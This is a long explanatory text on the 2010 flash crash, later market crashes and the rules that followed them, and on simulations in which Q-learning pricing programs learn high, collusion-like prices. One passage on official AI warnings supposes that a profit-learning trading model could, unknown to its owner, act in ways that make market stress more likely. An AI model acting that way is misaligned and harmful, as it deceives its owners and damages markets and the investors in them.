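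The data support the first half of this argument. On 3–5 May, High Frequency Traders made 34% of all aggressive sales. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts sold at a price before it dropped, but only 15% for the first 100 at the new price. On 6 May their share of those last 100 contracts fell to 39% as Opportunistic Traders sold more of them, but such drops were about three times as frequent as on an earlier day. The second half, that this drives market makers away, is still a conjecture. The economists could not measure the cost to market makers because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data after their first results came out.

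In 2014 they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they said only that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They acknowledged that outsiders are unlikely to be able to check either statement because the account records are confidential. The records also contain only completed trades. More than 99% of the bids in the E-Mini's order book disappeared between the morning and 2:45:28, and trade data alone cannot show how many were filled and how many were cancelled.

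## What caused the flash crash, and the rules that followed

People who disagree about the cause of the flash crash are often talking about different parts of it. The trigger is the event that starts a fall. The amplifier is the process by which one price drop causes the next. Fragility is the state of the market that lets a shock of a given size spread. In the earlier stop-loss example, the sale of four lots is the trigger, the stops are the amplifier, and the scarcity of bids below $1.50 is the fragility. Two people who blame different parts can both be right, but they will want different remedies, such as limiting large orders, pausing trading automatically, or requiring market makers to keep buying.

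### One large order

According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, a mutual fund's order to sell 75,000 E-Minis triggered the crash, fast reselling amplified it, and a thin order book made the market fragile. Most objections to this account concern the trigger.

CME Group pointed out that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest. But total sales include every resale, so net selling by investors is a better comparison, and by that measure the order was large. The fund's sales before the halt equaled about 42% of the net selling by investors that Kirilenko and colleagues recorded, and roughly matched the shortfall in investors' buying. Some investors may have bought only because the fund had pushed the price down, so the market would not have balanced exactly without the order.

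The fund's program belonged to its broker, Barclays Capital, according to Flood's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*. Eric Hunsader, the founder of the market-data firm Nanex, objected to the investigators' description of the program, saying the data showed that it did take price into account. A CFTC spokesman replied that investigators had interviewed both the fund and the broker and were confident of their description.

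Nanex also argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's trading data and found that it had. Kirilenko and colleagues report that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. The program was more aggressive than Nanex claimed, though it did not simply take whatever bids were available.

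Hunsader suspected a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the bids at all ten visible price levels. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he said this forced so many funds and shares to reprice that it overwhelmed the systems handling the data. The regulators did not name such a trader. Nanex also suspected quote stuffing, which means flooding an exchange with orders to slow competitors down. A Nasdaq executive, whose company had an interest in denying this, replied that there was "zero evidence" of it and plenty of quote withdrawal, according to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*.

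Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined completed trades and every change to the top ten levels of the E-Mini's order book. They found that message traffic in the E-Mini was heavy but not dramatically different from traffic on 9 August 2011, the exchange's busiest day for messages, when no comparable crash happened.

The share market did have a data problem. Public reports of trades in SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, arrived increasingly late from about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Stale prices may have frightened traders away, or the delay may have been a by-product of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell which, and call the finding preliminary.

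Hunsader's account and the official one name different triggers, but in both, firms amplified the crash by reselling contracts quickly. Hunsader told Flood that this reselling dried up liquidity and caused the collapse.

### Order flow too one-sided for market makers

Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, looked for fragility in the hours before the fund began to sell. A market maker loses money when its customers mostly trade in one direction and the price then moves their way. Easley and colleagues call such order flow toxic, and they measure it with an index called VPIN. To calculate it, they divide trading into buckets of equal volume V and estimate how many contracts in each bucket were sales started by a seller (S) and how many were purchases started by a buyer (B). VPIN is the average imbalance over the last n buckets:

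VPIN = (|S₁ − B₁| + … + |Sₙ − Bₙ|) / (n × V)

If every bucket of 1,000 contracts holds 700 sales and 300 purchases, VPIN is 0.4. If sales and purchases balance, it is zero.

Easley and colleagues wrote that by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, two minutes before the large order, VPIN had reached the highest level in the E-Mini's history. They argued that the crash might not have happened if market makers had stayed in the market.

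In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) recalculated the index and disagreed. VPIN had been higher on 26 or 49 of the roughly 600 earlier trading days in their sample, depending on the version of the index. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, they report that it reached its record only after the crash.

They also object to how Easley and colleagues estimate S and B, because the methods infer sales and purchases from price changes. A large price move therefore tends to raise VPIN whatever traders were doing. Because large moves usually come in clusters, VPIN will appear to predict turbulence. When Andersen and Bondarenko controlled for recent volatility and volume, its predictive power disappeared. At 2 p.m., the VIX relative to its average over the past month was already near its 99th percentile, while one version of VPIN was only around its 80th.

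Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) reply in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". They maintain that VPIN stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash, but Andersen and Bondarenko's figures contradict this. Andersen and Bondarenko add that readings above the 99% level are less rare than they sound, because VPIN produces about 50 readings a day. In the more recent version, readings that high occurred on about eight days a year.

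VPIN was therefore a poor alarm, but market makers can still withdraw when selling is one-sided. A 2008 model by the economists Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues describe, explains why there may be too few market makers, and the market may be fragile, even when each of them behaves sensibly. Staying in the market all day is costly, so they keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances. When a rare large imbalance occurs, they buy only after the price has fallen far enough to pay them for the risk.

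### The break between futures and shares

Arbitrage normally lets someone who sells futures reach people who want to buy shares. If it stops, the seller can reach only buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that this happened on 6 May, though they describe their evidence as "suggestive". Part of that evidence is that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were the first to crash, as Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

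For the index as a whole, they date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the low. The E-Mini had already fallen about 3% since 2:41, so the breakdown can't have triggered the fall in futures, though it may have deepened it in the last minute.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether the two markets had become disconnected. On Nasdaq, offers to buy and sell SPY usually shifted 7 or 8 milliseconds after the E-Mini's price changed. This continued until the five-second halt, so a failed data link is unlikely to explain the earlier breakdown. After the halt, the response disappeared until about 2:55. For roughly three of those minutes, SPY was at times the equivalent of five or more index points above the E-Mini. Arbitrage should have closed the gap, but Aldrich and colleagues suspect that many arbitrageurs had reached their position limits.

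The price recovered quickly after the halt, but the link between the two markets took much longer to recover, which makes the halt less clearly a success. In a 2011 speech, CME Group said that the market reopened three ticks higher and then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

Yueshen estimates that the break cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of its order. A fund that had planned the crash would be very unlikely to have kept selling into it at that cost.

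### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. Peterson (2015) reports in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* that he allegedly made $40 million.

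Alaric Securities' *Guy trading at home caused the flash crash* quotes the criminal complaint, which includes a June 2009 email from Sarao asking for help to program "a cancel if close function" that would cancel an order when the market came near it. His program typically added fake sell orders for 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh price levels, 2,400 in all. If the best offer was 1,100 points, the fake orders were between 1,100.75 and 1,101.50. They moved with the price, so they stayed visible but almost never traded. Anyone who thought they were real had a reason to lower their own price.

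US prosecutors said that on 6 May Sarao's program ran for more than two hours and at times accounted for over a fifth of all sell orders in the visible order book. He had cancelled those orders by about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. His plea established that he deceived other traders, but neither offence requires proof that he caused a crash.

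Aldrich and colleagues estimated how much Sarao's orders could have moved the price, using data from 34 trading days from April 2010 to August 2011. They compared the imbalance between offers and bids in each five-second interval with the price change in the next. An extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. At an index level of 1,100, that is about 0.0015 points, less than a hundredth of the smallest price move the exchange allows. By comparison, the E-Mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt. They also estimated tiny effects using a second model, which tracked the effects for just over two minutes.

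They also found that the order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a similar crash, so fake orders alone were not enough to cause one.

Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, had found that such imbalances do affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues' closest equivalent to his test gave an effect of similar size and direction, but it was not statistically significant. Their method also measures only the average effect of a few seconds' imbalance, mostly on calmer days. Two hours of apparent selling pressure might have affected prices differently, for instance by prompting slower traders to leave the market, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can disprove this.

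According to one simulation study, the large order and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash. In the simulation, two high-frequency traders deal with a third participant who represents everybody else, and the chance of a crash depends on how much fast trading there is relative to trading by ordinary investors. The study also suggests that the market may have been so close to a tipping point that any of millions of actions could have set off the crash. If so, how the market got into that state matters more than which action was the trigger.

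Sarao's deceit changes the answer to one of the three questions about emergent outcomes. His program was not reasonable, judged alone, because he had it built to mislead. If it contributed to the crash, then the crash did not come only from innocent programs. Sarao wanted small price movements that he could trade on repeatedly, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody could have foreseen a collapse. On the government's account, then, his manipulation set off a far larger result than he had planned. If Aldrich and colleagues are right, the crash would probably have happened without him.

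The case is also a reason for caution when investigators find no sign of intentional harm, because a manipulator was active on the afternoon of the crash but was not publicly identified for five years. In 2010, CME Group told the regulators' advisory committee that it had found no trading in its markets that appeared erroneous or that caused the break in share prices. After the arrest, CME Group (2015) stood by its conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash but offered to review any new information.

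### Bands, halts and the end of stub quotes

Regulators began planning new rules without waiting for agreement on what triggered the crash. Two weeks afterward, SEC chair Mary Schapiro described plans to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. CME Group asked for changes including uniform price limits, brief automatic pauses in the share market, fixed standards for cancelling trades and an end to stub quotes, the placeholder bids and offers that had produced trades at a penny. Most of the rules that followed deal with the factors that amplified the crash and with the damage to individual shares.

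The SEC banned stub quotes starting in December 2010. For most large companies' shares, a market maker must now keep its quotes within 8% of the best price during most of the day. If the best bid is $40, the market maker can't enter a bid below $36.80. But it usually has to bid for only 100 shares, so the rule removes absurd prices without adding much liquidity.

Price bands, known as limit up-limit down, began to replace the first single-share pauses in April 2013. For large companies, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and no trade can take place outside it. If the best offer drops to the lower limit and buyers do not take it within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction. On 6 May 2010, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes. With a reference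 price of $39.98, the band would have blocked trades below $37.98.

The third change was to the halts that stop all share trading. Before the crash, the first of these required a 10% fall in the Dow, which is why none occurred on 6 May. Since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. At its low on 6 May 2010, the market had fallen past the 7% threshold. The pandemic triggered the new halts for the first time in March 2020, four times that month.

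### Two later crashes

On 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day, most of them exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrageurs usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning many of the shares had not yet started trading or were also paused, so arbitrageurs could not reliably value the basket or sell it as a hedge, and some stopped buying the funds.

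A price band can then move down with the price. Suppose a fund falls to its lower limit, pauses and reopens 10% lower for lack of buyers. The reopening price becomes the new reference, and the band now allows another fall. After three such rounds the fund has lost 27%, even if the shares it holds have lost only 5%. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly lost about a quarter of its value, while the index never fell much more than 5%. Each pause was sensible for one security, but many uncoordinated pauses broke the link between the prices of funds and the shares they held, which made the falls worse. The exchanges have since changed how trading restarts, so that a security reopens first on its main exchange and the auction can be extended to allow more time for buyers to enter.

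The Nordic crash of 2 May 2022 began when a Citigroup trader in London, who meant to sell shares worth $58 million, entered the number in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, found that its controls blocked $255 billion of this. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm set to sell the shares over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. By then the main Stockholm index had fallen by about 8%, and it recovered most of the loss within minutes.

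The American price bands did not apply in Europe, where each exchange sets its own thresholds for interrupting trading. Those thresholds did not prevent the fall, which happened on a British public holiday, when trading was thin. An error triggered the fall, but the programs that withdrew bids or sold into the decline may all have worked as intended. The episode therefore resembles one seller misplacing a decimal point in a price and other sellers' repricing programs following it. A limit inside the bank that the trader could not override would have stopped the order before it reached any market, whereas price bands act only after a bad order has started to move prices.

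### Official warnings about AI in trading

Central banks and international bodies are now asking whether programs that learn will make such events more likely. The International Monetary Fund, in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, found that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content had risen from 19% in 2017 to more than half each year since 2020. Patents show what firms are developing, which may differ from what they use. The IMF advised exchanges and regulators to review their trading halts. A month later the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned that firms relying on the same models and data might trade in the same direction at once.

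The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model that learns from profits could find that it earns more in times of stress, and then act in ways that make stress more likely. It could do this without its owner asking for it or knowing about it. Sarao had to ask a programmer for a tool that would deceive other traders, and his email became evidence against him. If a learning program arrived at a similar tactic, there might be no such request to find. None of the three bodies that gave these warnings identified a market crash that an AI system had caused in this way.

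Regulators would also need to recognise a fragile market before it fails. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth*, a study of the turbulence that followed new American tariffs in April 2025, argues that the number of waiting orders can be misleading on its own. It recommends also measuring how far trades move the price.

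## Tacit collusion and how learning algorithms reach it

Two shops that both charge $15 for something that would cost $12 under competition attract little attention compared with a crash or a runaway price, and they may keep charging that price for years. The owners may have agreed on it, or each may have learned that a price cut starts a price war. Economists have used simulations to test whether pricing programs can learn this too, by trial and error and without being told to cooperate.

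### What makes a high price collusive

In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement because each expects to be punished for undercutting. The punishment is a period of low prices that costs the firm more than it gained by undercutting.

If the owners of two bakeries on the same street meet and agree to charge $5 a loaf, they are colluding explicitly. If they never speak, but both stay at $5 because each has learned that the other responds to a price cut within a day, they are colluding tacitly. If both raise their prices from $3 to $3.20 in the week that flour becomes more expensive, they are responding to higher costs, not colluding. Explicit cartels often rely on the threat of a price war too, so only the agreement distinguishes them from tacit collusion.

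Price records rarely show what sellers expected. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the best-known experiment in this field, therefore examined both the prices that pricing programs reach and how they respond when one undercuts another. Its definition of collusion, taken from the economist Joseph Harrington, requires both high prices and a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. Competition law, by contrast, is mostly concerned with whether firms made an agreement.

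### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose that each bakery chooses a high or a low price every week, with these weekly profits:

| | The other bakery prices high | The other bakery prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **You price high** | $10 each | $2 for you, $18 for the other |
| **You price low** | $18 for you, $2 for the other | $6 each |

If the bakeries compete for only one week, each does better by pricing low. It earns $18 instead of $10 if the other prices high, and $6 instead of $2 if the other prices low. Both therefore price low and earn $6, although each would earn $10 if both priced high. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

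If the bakeries compete every week with no known end, each can make its price depend on what happened before. The simplest strategy of this kind, the grim trigger, is to price high until any bakery prices low, then price low forever. Whether this deters undercutting depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives a week later. If δ is 0.9, next week's dollar is worth 90 cents now.

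A bakery that keeps its price high earns 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A bakery that undercuts earns 18 once and 6 in every later week, which adds up to 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ). High prices hold if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 2/3. With δ at 0.9, keeping the price high is worth $100 and undercutting is worth $72. With δ at 0.5, the values are $20 and $24, so the high price collapses.

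The threat is believable because carrying it out is in the punisher's interest. Once the other bakery prices low for good, the punisher earns $6 a week by pricing low and only $2 by pricing high. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. An undercutter gains $8 in the first week and loses $4 in each week of punishment, so three weeks of low prices are enough if δ is at least about 0.81. Two weeks are never enough, because the discounted loss is less than $8.

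Software can make these conditions easier to meet. If programs check each other's prices every hour, an undercutter earns its $18 for only an hour, and each round is so short that δ is very close to 1.

However, the arithmetic shows only that high prices can last, not how sellers arrive at them. Pricing low every week is also stable, and so are many patterns in between. People find it hard to settle on a high price without talking. A survey of older laboratory experiments, which Calvano and colleagues quote, found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. Some later experiments found it more often. Sceptics expected pricing programs to have the same difficulty coordinating.

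### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table in which each row stands for a state, the information it bases its choice on, such as the prices that both bakeries charged last week. Each column stands for an action, here a price it could charge now. The number in each cell, the Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards.

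After every round the program updates one cell, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and π is the profit the program has just earned. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the row for that state. The discount factor is δ, as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest round relative to all earlier rounds.

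Suppose both bakeries priced high last week, and one of them uses such a program. In the row for that state, the cell for the high price holds 100 and the cell for the low price holds 102, so the program prices low and earns 18. The other bakery now prices low as well, and the best number in the row for the new state is only 65. With δ at 0.9, the latest round gives a value of 18 + 0.9 × 65 = 76.5. With α at 0.1, the cell for the low price becomes 0.9 × 102 + 0.1 × 76.5 = 99.45. This is less than 100, so the program will keep its price high the next time both bakeries have priced high. The table contains no representation of a rival or a threat, and retaliation affects the program only by lowering the value of the states that follow an undercut.

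A program that always chose the highest number would never test the other prices, so it sometimes picks one at random, which is called exploration. In Calvano and colleagues' scheme, the probability of a random choice in round t is e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and falls towards zero. When β is 0.000004, the program chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million.

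With enough exploration, a single Q-learning program in an environment with fixed rules will eventually find the best strategy. Two programs that learn by interacting with each other have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the conditions the other is learning about. Researchers can't yet predict the outcome mathematically, so they have to run simulations.

### The simulated market

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs sell similar but not identical products. A standard formula, the logit demand model, gives the share of customers who buy product 1:

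q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

The p's are the two prices, a₁ and a₂ measure the products' quality, and a₀ measures the appeal of buying neither. The smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper product. In the main version, both products have quality 2 and cost 1 to make, μ is 1/4 and a₀ is 0. The first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

At this market's competitive price of 1.473, each seller serves about 47% of customers and earns 0.223 a round. At the monopoly price of 1.925, each serves 36%, more than a quarter of customers buy nothing, and each seller earns 0.338. That is 51% more than under competition, according to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment.

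The programs started without any of this information and could not communicate. Each chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Their memory covered one round, so the state was the previous round's pair of prices, which gave 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95, far above the roughly 0.4 needed for a grim trigger to support the monopoly price in this market. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, and each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

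To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist selling both products. In the bakeries' game, average profits of $9.40 a week would give a profit gain of (9.40 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 0.85.

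The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for nearly every learning rate (α) and pace of exploration (β) tested. In the version studied most closely, with α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004, it was 85%. In 28% of those sessions both programs settled on the same constant price, in 37% they settled on two different constant prices, and in the rest prices repeated in a short cycle.

The measure slightly overstates the programs' collusion, because most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive one. According to den Boer and colleagues' figures, two sellers that picked prices at random from the 15 would earn 0.280 a round, a profit gain of about 50%. The programs had almost stopped choosing at random by the end of a session, so random choice doesn't explain the result. When Calvano and colleagues extended the range of prices down to just below cost, the gain fell but stayed above 60%.

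The economists also checked that prices fell when punishment could not work. Programs without memory, which cannot react to an undercut, priced almost competitively. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, of which about 12 percentage points could come from the spacing of the available prices. The gain rose slightly when δ fell further, which the theory doesn't predict, and they suspected a side effect of the learning rule.

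### One program is forced to cut its price

The programs might still have kept prices high only because they had not learned to undercut. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took control of one program for a single round after a session had settled, and made it charge the price that would earn the most in that round against the rival's current price. The program then returned to its own strategy, while the rival followed its own throughout.

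In the next round the rival cut its price sharply, and the program that had undercut kept its price low too. When both programs had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Compared with leaving the price alone, undercutting lowered the program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it reduced profit in more than 95% of cases.

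After a small forced price cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut before recovering. Calvano and colleagues regarded this as a sign of punishment, because a system that was simply drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away. The programs never learned the grim trigger strategy. A random experiment would eventually have set it off and left both programs at low prices, so only forgiving strategies could survive the exploration.

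Den Boer and colleagues object that other strategies can produce the same pattern. They show this in a version of the market with only two prices, competitive and monopoly. Suppose program A prices low only after a round in which it undercut B, and B prices low only after a round in which A undercut it. If A is forced to undercut, it earns 0.368 in that round. Both then price low and earn 0.223, and in the following round both return to the high price. A has earned 0.591 over two rounds instead of the 0.675 it would have earned had both kept the high price, so the undercut appears to have been punished. But if B undercuts, A keeps charging the high price, and B can earn 0.368 in every round by continuing to undercut. A's strategy therefore doesn't deter B from undercutting, and a test that forces only A to undercut would miss this.

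Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, searched for such weaknesses in the full market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched learning off, and reproduced the original result by forcing one program to cut its price. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, both prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006, and the cut lost money in 92%. They then calculated the most profitable way to deviate from each pair's high prices, given the rival's fixed strategy. This deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average, and at least one program could have gained from deviating in all but one pair.

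Forcing a seller to cut its price for one round can lose it money even when a better plan would be profitable, because the seller then returns to its own strategy and joins the price war. A seller that also chose every later price could exploit its rival's predictable reactions. The programs in the simulation never learned such a plan.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival then cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, much as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same pattern. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their sessions and concluded that the programs had learned to resume cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the return to high prices is not evidence of punishment, because it would follow any disturbance.

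The new figures are hard to reconcile with some of the old ones. In about half of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, neither program could have done better against its rival at the prices they reached, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute those numbers. Their own programs trained for a fixed 2 million rounds with a restart every 10,000, and they repeated the audit on only five pairs trained in the original way. In a later paper that predates this audit, Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation. They call the collusion genuine because of how the programs responded to forced price cuts and because it weakens when future profits count for less.

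Prices were well above the competitive level in both studies. The audit casts doubt on whether a threat keeps them there, and prices in a simulation can also stay high without one. This doubt matters for enforcement because Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated market. Forcing a single price cut would be too weak a test of whether a threat keeps prices high.

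### Sellers who move in turn

Real pricing programs rarely change their prices at the same time. The two that priced the fly book took turns, some hours apart. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied Q-learning in a market where sellers take turns. Each seller sets a price, keeps it for two rounds, and sees only the rival's current price before choosing again. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and a tie splits them. At a price p between 0 and 1, customers buy 1 − p in total. The sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where each earns 0.125 a round. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle of gradual undercutting in which each seller earns about 0.061 a round.

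When the programs had seven prices to choose from, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with profits above the benchmark and neither program able to gain by changing its strategy. The price was exactly 0.5 in 241 of these runs. When Klein forced one program to undercut the other in those runs, prices fell for a few rounds and then jumped back to 0.5, and the undercutter lost money overall.

But when he offered the programs 25 prices, almost no run settled on a stable price. The programs undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back up, and the undercutting started again. The same program always made the jump, at its own expense, while the other benefited. Average profits were still above the benchmark, but the program that made the jumps could usually have earned more with a different strategy. The high prices in these cycles were therefore supracompetitive without being collusive in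 the strict sense. Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which set prices at the same time, were less affected by a larger choice of prices, and their profit gain was still 70% with 100 prices.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero added it to Klein's market and found that profits stayed above the competitive level, but price wars replaced stable high prices and regular cycles as conditions became less predictable.

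### How long the training takes

With a typical learning rate and pace of exploration, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its prices every 15 minutes would need about 24 years and would spend much of that time trying prices at random.

Den Boer and colleagues traced the delay to exploration, again using the market with two prices. Reward and punishment can't teach anything to a rival that mostly chooses at random. Under their settings, the grim trigger could not be stable before round 6,633, when exploration had fallen to about half of all choices. A more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, prices high after any round in which both sellers charged the same price, and low otherwise. It became possible only at round 12,308, and even then the programs reached it only if both happened to try the high price together often enough.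 Of 1,000 simulations, 41% ended with both programs using the forgiving strategy and 2.4% with both using the grim trigger. Most of the others settled on pairs of strategies that were not stable in the economist's sense, although many of these also produced high prices.

The delay also makes the gains nearly worthless to the programs, because they discount future profit. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 rounds makes up less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit. This objection depends partly on the choice of 0.95. With that discount factor, a shop with 15-minute rounds would value a dollar earned tomorrow at less than one cent, and no real firm is so impatient. But a more realistic value doesn't solve the problem, because Q-learning works badly when the discount factor is very close to 1. In the two-price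 market, the share of simulations that ended in collusion fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged from the start that Q-learning is slow, because it updates one cell of its table at a time. They chose it because it is simple enough to analyse. They also pointed out that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that other methods learn faster. The economist Matthias Hettich later found that deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, reach collusive outcomes sooner, according to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026). *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more modern neural-network methods learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, though only in some of the runs.

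### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

Firms could also avoid the wait by training their programs in a simulated market before using them in a real one. That helps only if what a program learns with one partner also works with another. In the original experiment, each program was tested with the same partner it had trained with.

Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning, matched them with partners from other sessions, and let them keep learning without random exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds. At 15 minutes per round, 40,000 rounds would take more than a year.

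When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the same swap with learning switched off, collusion did not recover. Their measure of it, which uses prices instead of profits, fell by 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. They describe an earlier study in which Eschenbaum and colleagues got a similar result with 20 prices and attributed it to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to one partner. But in that study, collusion survived a change of partner if each program was given only its own last price. Less detailed information about the market may therefore make collusion easier to carry over to a new partner.

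In practice a firm would probably neither freeze its program nor give it a million rounds to adapt. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied the cases in between. Each seller picks a type of pretrained program and a rule for how quickly it adapts, and the two programs then play for a limited number of rounds. They simulated many pairings to find which choices were best responses to each other. When both sellers had the same costs, every kind of algorithm they tried had at least one stable pair of choices that led to collusion. For Q-learning, collusion was weaker when the programs had less time to play. The pretrained pairs showed no sign of credible threats, which fits the 2026 audit.

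### Identical sellers

In the main experiments the two sellers had equal costs and equally good products, which should make it easier to settle on a price. Calvano and colleagues therefore lowered one seller's cost from 1 to 0.5, and the profit gain fell only from 85% to 76%. The seller with higher costs got a disproportionate share of the gain. Adding sellers reduced the profit gain more, to 64% with three and 56% with four. When a competitor entered and left the market at random, the gain dropped below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable share of cases.

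Calvano and colleagues gave both sellers the same learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues found that unequal costs matter much more when each seller instead picks the program that serves it best; they then suppress most of the collusion.

The two programs in the original experiment also both used Q-learning, with the same settings and the same list of prices, and started in the same round. Some of this similarity is unnecessary, since Klein got comparable results when the two programs had different learning rates. But Calvano and colleagues listed competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open question. Den Boer and colleagues add that a seller would have little reason to stay with Q-learning, because a simple alternative earned more against it. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, they argue that so much synchronisation between competitors suggests an explicit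 cartel agreement. If the sellers did need such an agreement, the high prices would be planned rather than emergent.

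## High algorithmic prices that are not collusion

Pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level even when no threat of punishment deters undercutting. They may stop experimenting too early, or misestimate demand because their trial prices move together. Prices can also be high because one seller's software is faster than its rival's, or because a seller steers a rival's learning program towards high prices.

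### Programs that stop experimenting too soon

In the earlier example of the two bakeries, each earned $10 if both priced high and $6 if both priced low. If only one priced low, it earned $18 and the other earned $2. Suppose both now use Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profit. Each program's table then holds only two numbers, its estimates of what the high and low prices earn. Without a record of past prices, neither program can punish an undercut.

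Suppose also that both tables start with estimates that are too high, $20 for the high price and $18 for the low one. Each new result counts for half of the updated estimate, and both programs always choose the price with the higher estimate.

| Round | Both charge | Each earns | New estimate, high price | New estimate, low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | $10 | $15.00 | $18.00 |
| 2 | Low | $6 | $15.00 | $12.00 |
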